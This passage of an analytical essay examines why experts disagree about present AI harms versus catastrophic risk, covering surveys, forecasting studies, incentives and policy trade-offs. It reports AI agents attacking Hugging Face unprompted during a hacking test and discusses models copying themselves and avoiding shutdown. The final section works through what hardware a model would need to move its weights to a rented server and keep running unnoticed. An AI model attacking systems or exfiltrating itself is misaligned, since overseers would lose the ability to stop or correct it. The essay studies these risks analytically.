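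One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, too close to the usual threshold to dismiss the result for that reason alone. The larger third experiment gives a better reason for doubt, because it found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. Overall, the study is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about present harms.

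The experiments can't show whether talk of catastrophe changes what governments and funders do. Participants read a handful of headlines, whereas a minister may hear the same message from lobbyists for years. In the main ratings, participants could also score both risks nine out of ten, without having to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

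Lawmakers kept working on AI while people argued about extinction. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. But a count of bills doesn't show which harms they covered, or what legislators would have done without the extinction debate. A proper test would track how grants, staff and parliamentary time shifted after prominent warnings, and compare those shifts with changes in places where the warnings got less attention.

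### Measures that serve both concerns

In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025), a security researcher at Anthropic, argues that people worried about present misuse and people worried about catastrophe from AGI should work together, since one risk being real doesn't make the other less real. He compares them to protesters outside a coal power plant. Some live nearby and complain about the soot, while others live far away and worry about the climate, but both oppose people who want the power whatever the consequences.

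The analogy also shows the limits of an alliance. Burning less coal reduces both soot and carbon dioxide, but a filter on the chimney can catch the soot and let the carbon dioxide through. Similarly, a filter that blocks requests for phishing emails does not stop agents from escaping during a test.

Carlini also brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which he drafted, reports that an earlier workshop tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years. The two groups agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should check their systems. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers and more technical expertise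 in government, and they agreed that autonomous AI should not control critical systems.

They agreed on this despite disagreeing completely about the long-term future. That makes these measures attractive to someone who can't decide whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in a thousand. If reducing fraud and hacking is enough to justify a measure, any reduction in AGI risk is an added benefit.

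Security is probably the best example of work that reduces both risks. A patched server is harder for both a ransomware gang and a runaway agent to break into, and good protection for a model's weights can stop both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests another link: the harm AI does now could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country where people no longer trust any video might respond badly to a pandemic. This mechanism is plausible but hasn't been measured. If it is right, the expected losses from the two risks can't simply be calculated separately.

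Monitoring and incident reporting can help with both present misuse and possible catastrophe only if they cover AI companies' own agents as well as their customers. A company that monitors customer accounts may catch a fraudster and still miss what its own agents are doing, as OpenAI did in July. A reporting law that covers only customers' activity has the same gap.

### Where the concerns conflict

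The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that promoting open releases would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They don't think a compromise would work, because a measure that helps in one case can do damage in the other. Openness gives defenders and independent researchers good tools and stops a few companies from controlling the technology, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public.

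People who worry about misuse may agree or disagree with people who worry about AGI on whether to restrict open weights, depending on which harm they fear most. Someone whose main fear is a terrorist with a biology model has as much reason to restrict them as someone who fears losing control of AI, while someone who worries about underfunded hospitals, or about governments and companies abusing their power, has more reason to favour openness.

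Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting openness for now and being ready to change course. Changing course is harder after too much openness than after too much restriction, because a government can relax strict rules but can only stop future releases, not recall past ones. However, restricting open models in one country achieves little if developers elsewhere publish equally capable ones a few months later.

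Surveillance raises a similar problem. A chatbot that could read users' search histories would be better at recognising a would-be poisoner, but it would also hold a lot of private information about everyone else. Amodei himself warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead towards "an autocratic surveillance state".

Measuring one risk can increase the other. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Testers can reduce the danger by disconnecting the test machines from the internet and having someone watch the agents, but these precautions make each test slower and more expensive, and they exclude some of the conditions a real attacker would face.

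## Why practitioners put the emphasis in different places

Practitioners drew opposite conclusions from the same incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who heads threat intelligence at the security firm SentinelOne, told Johnson in September 2026 that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the same month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

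The two sides may differ because of what they see at work, which attackers they have in mind, how far ahead they look, how a mistake would hurt them, or what they stand to gain. Each explanation predicts who is likely to worry and what would change their minds, so surveys and experiments can partly test it.

### What people see at work

People who respond to computer break-ins mostly see stolen passwords and unpatched servers, while staff at AI laboratories may use a model months before its release. If this difference in experience explains the disagreement, people who have worked more with strong models should expect more from AI, and sharing evidence should bring the two sides closer.

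A survey from August 2026 supports the first prediction. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults surveyed had similar views of what AI could already do. They differed more in their experience of using it. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut some tasks to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of staff.

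In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers suggest that the groups have different experiences of AI rather than different theories of the economy. But people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic. The survey also asked about abilities and jobs, not misuse.

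The second prediction has less support. Most of the forecasters who learned the results of the Active Site trial did not lower their estimates of outbreak risk.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a different effect of closeness, the "certainty trough", in which the people nearest a technology are less certain about it than those one step away. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think their survey of 4,260 AI researchers fits this idea because the answers varied so much. But opinions in a group can vary even if each member is quite certain.

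### Which attacker they have in mind

If people disagree because they imagine different attackers, they should agree more once someone specifies the attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, which surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, shows why this might work. Of those surveyed, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to American security, but respondents disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes were the main danger in biology and chemistry.

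They also disagreed about whether a model that can design a pathogen creates a real risk, since somebody still has to produce and spread it. This may partly be the same disagreement as the one about which actors to fear, because production is a huge obstacle for a lone novice but a much smaller one for a state with its own laboratories. A simple check would be whether the people who feared states were also the ones who took design ability seriously, but the survey report doesn't include this.

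The same confusion can occur with hacking. Hughes and colleagues studied open criminal forums and left out states and organised gangs, so their advice not to panic doesn't contradict a warning about Chinese spies. But specifying the attacker can't settle every dispute. Google and Proofpoint both describe criminals who turn software updates into attacks, but they differ about how well this works.

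The practitioners' survey is a limited guide to the security profession. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic AI risk, supported the survey, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Security staff who spend their days responding to alerts might have answered differently.

### How far ahead they look

The best evidence on time horizons comes from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). The institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about catastrophe from AI and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone in the worried group was an expert in the field. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read background material, debated online and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

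At the end of the study, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance, and the median worried participant a 20% chance, that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Yet both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of this at 90%, and the median worried participant put it at 88%.

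They disagreed about what would happen after that. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the median risk estimates were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the worried group, nearly closing a gap that had been more than a hundredfold. But the institute had changed both the period and the range of harms, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the longer period alone.

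People who believe AGI is coming don't necessarily make it their main concern. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable. Only 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not agree. The larger difference was over hype, which was the main worry of 10% of those who doubted that AGI was inevitable and 2% of those who believed it.

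### What a mistake would cost them

Two people can agree on the probability of a threat and still disagree about whether to act. Suppose acting on a false alarm causes a loss F and ignoring a real threat causes a loss M. If acting on a real threat prevents all of M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of the threat is above F / (F + M).

In an invented example, a security team that shuts down a server unnecessarily loses $50,000 of business, and an intrusion it ignores costs $500,000. The team should act only if the chance of an intrusion is above about 9%. For a biosecurity planner, an unnecessary precaution wastes $100 million, and failing to prevent an outbreak costs $1 trillion. The planner should act if the chance of an outbreak is above 0.01%. If each threat has a 1% chance, only the planner should act.

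People can also disagree about the probability and want the same policy. One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%.

Some people also let how harmful a mistake would be affect the probability they state. A planner may reasonably prepare for an unlikely attack because missing it would be terrible, but this doesn't make the attack likely. Similarly, a security team that has wasted many nights on false alarms may have good reason to ignore weak warnings, but those false alarms don't make the next threat less real.

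### Whether laboratories profit from fear

The accusation that AI companies exaggerate danger for profit is often linked to the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used it for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so helps advertise it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI, joking that doom is what people predict "when they're selling something". Hughes and colleagues also use it against AI executives, arguing that talk of AGI makes the technology look powerful enough to attract investors and encourages rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

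Critics made both accusations after Anthropic published the post "When AI Builds Itself" on 4 June 2026. The company said that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, and that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, called this "a clever marketing trick" in the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. She said that Anthropic had no substantial evidence of growing autonomy, that its best models continually needed people to check their work, and that it was shifting responsibility from its designers to a computer network.

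The timing added to the suspicion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before, and that investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call for a slowdown was genuine.

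A leaked Anthropic draft for a federal AI law is more direct evidence about regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A company that only wanted to burden smaller rivals would probably want strict rules, whereas this draft might have reduced the rules Anthropic itself faces. Either way, the company's commercial interests could have influenced the proposal.

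Birhane's argument about evidence is separate from her argument about motive. Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its systems, but people could still have been checking that code, and the company acknowledged that AI was not yet building its own successors. The share of code an AI writes is also a poor measure of its independence. But in July, about a month after Birhane spoke, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions from anyone. Those agents were a different company's system and did not design a successor, but the attack is substantial evidence that AI agents can act on their own.

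### Costly actions and people who leave

One reply to the marketing charge is that Anthropic has sometimes given up money. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after the company refused to remove precautions that prevented the model from making autonomous decisions to kill people in war. OpenAI took over the work. A business that cared only about sales would probably have given in. But Ian Dodson, who runs an education company in Dublin, told the Irish Examiner that Anthropic was now trying to live up to its reputation as "the moral guys", so the refusal may have had some marketing value. The refusal is also weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

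Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public is more relevant, because the company gave up sales over a danger it had described. But the decision also brought publicity, so it wasn't purely a sacrifice. AISI's tests of the model are better evidence for that particular warning.

Warnings from former employees are harder to explain as marketing, since people who warned only to help their employer should stop when they leave. Lichtenberg lists several who continued. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in 2024 that safety had come second to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with warnings in February and September 2026.

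Some current staff have also made statements that are hard to explain as advertising. Hubinger backed Coxon and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

These people are not a random sample, because an employee who is content with a company's safety work rarely writes a public resignation letter about it. Those who leave may still own shares or want attention for a new project. A large audience also doesn't make a warning more credible. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, while Sharma's got about 1 million in its first two days. Lichtenberg partly attributes this to an "availability cascade", in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible the more often people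 hear it.

Surveys of ordinary industry researchers also count against the simple theory that incentives at AI companies lead people there to exaggerate danger. If that were true, industry researchers should sound more alarmed than academics. O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%).

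Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts whether catastrophic risks were overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Only about 18 respondents came from industry, so the difference between industry and academia could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large for that, although there were only about 10 safety researchers and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

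These results don't rule out self-interest among chief executives, who have more to gain than a typical engineer. But they suggest that the alarm is concentrated among some company leaders and people who work on safety, rather than shared across industry.

### Other people's interests

Security firms can profit from either an alarmist or a measured message. CrowdStrike and Google publish alarming figures about AI attacks and sell protection against them. Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne wants businesses to concentrate on strengthening their systems, which is what his company sells. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official who is now chief strategy officer at Merlin Group, told Johnson that monitoring and tighter permissions could help manage badly behaved agents. Selena Larson's criticism of AI "marketing nonsense" deserves some extra trust because her own employer, Proofpoint, warns customers about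 AI threats.

Open-weight developers benefit when people think the marginal risk of their models is low. AISI's outside check of Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore deserves more trust than the tests Moonshot cited when it released the model.

Professional sceptics have less money at stake, but they have reputations to protect. Giansiracusa writes books about algorithms and society, and Narayanan and Kapoor published a book called *AI Snake Oil*. Someone known for debunking hype would find it embarrassing to say that the claims were right. Birhane's laboratory exists to hold AI companies to account, so it is more likely to look for a company's failures than for its accurate warnings.

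People who worry about catastrophe also have interests. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which runs a large survey of researchers, received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from others who had backed campaigns on existential risk. Some researchers suspected that this funding had shaped the survey's questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask about existential risk. Open Philanthropy, another funder concerned about AI catastrophe, paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and Open Philanthropy staff helped find the worried participants.

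### How much a motive should count

A motive matters because it makes a person more likely to give a warning even when there is no danger. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A company with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. After a warning from that company, the analyst should raise the estimate to 69%:

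(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

If the company profits from fear and would also warn 60% of the time about a harmless model, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. If the company would warn equally often in either case, the estimate should stay at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the company is somehow more likely to warn about harmless models than dangerous ones.

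A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to a reassurance from someone who profits from calm. Motives matter much less when other people can check the evidence. Accepting a company's word that an attack happened takes a lot of trust, while accepting the result of a hacking test that AISI can repeat takes very little.

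### What narrowed the gap and what did not

Eight weeks of argument barely changed the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall was partly due to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

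Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Differences in short-term predictions explained little either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair.

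The sceptics and the worried group started from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics thought it usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. The Hugging Face attack was roughly the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted, and asking the same 22 people again would show whether it changed their minds.

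Field found a similar division. In one cluster of beliefs, AI is a tool that people can turn off, and in the other it is an agent that may develop its own drive to survive. People in the "tool" cluster knew less about AI safety research. Field takes this as a reason to teach the basic concepts, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics remained sceptical even though they knew the arguments.

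*Why They Disagree* (2025), a computer analysis of arguments made by prominent guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, concluded that people disagree about AI risk mainly over causes and predictions, not moral values, which fits the institute's project. But podcast guests choose which reasons to give in public, and the analysis did not cover their private ones.

Surveys can also make experts seem to disagree more than they do. Only 3.4% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named existential risk as their single greatest worry, while 10.6% named malicious use. In the AI Impacts survey, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, according to Field. These results are compatible, because a researcher may think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry most about criminals. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, so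 the total for loss-of-control fears is higher than 3.4%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used a third method and found a different result. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They placed dangerous AI capabilities among the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in the summer of 2024, and only 7.6% of the people they invited responded, so changes in the models and in who answered may also explain some of the difference.

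### Finding the point where two analysts part

Coxon says people could not "unplug" a deployed frontier model because it would copy itself elsewhere. Matt Tait, the former GCHQ specialist who answered him, sees "zero chance" of this. Five questions help to find exactly where they disagree.

1. Do they mean the same event? Largely, since both are talking about a model that copies itself and keeps running without its developer's permission. Neither is talking about criminals who misuse a model.
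2. Do they mean the same models at the same time? Perhaps not. Tait refers to Anthropic's most capable models as they are now. Coxon gives no date, and a later model might run on cheaper machines.
3. What does each claim rest on? Tait's argument is about hardware. Coxon knows the models from the inside, but the reported remark includes no measurement that others can check.
4. What would either mistake cost? If Tait is wrong, a company may have no way to stop the copies. If Coxon is wrong, the company may waste money on containment. Both could still support a cheap precaution, such as limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights.
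5. What observation would change their minds? Neither has said, but the hardware argument suggests one.

A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Holding one copy would take 63 home computers with 16 gigabytes each, and they would have to exchange data over the internet for every word, which would be extremely slow. This supports Tait's objection to the idea that a model could spread through ordinary computers. But one server with eight 141-gigabyte AI chips could hold the same model, and many data centres rent out such servers.

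The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether a model could get such a server, move its weights there and keep running unnoticed. Testers could try this on an isolated network with a copy of a real model. This question is also close to the one about METR that would have slightly shifted both groups' views in the Forecasting Research Institute's project.
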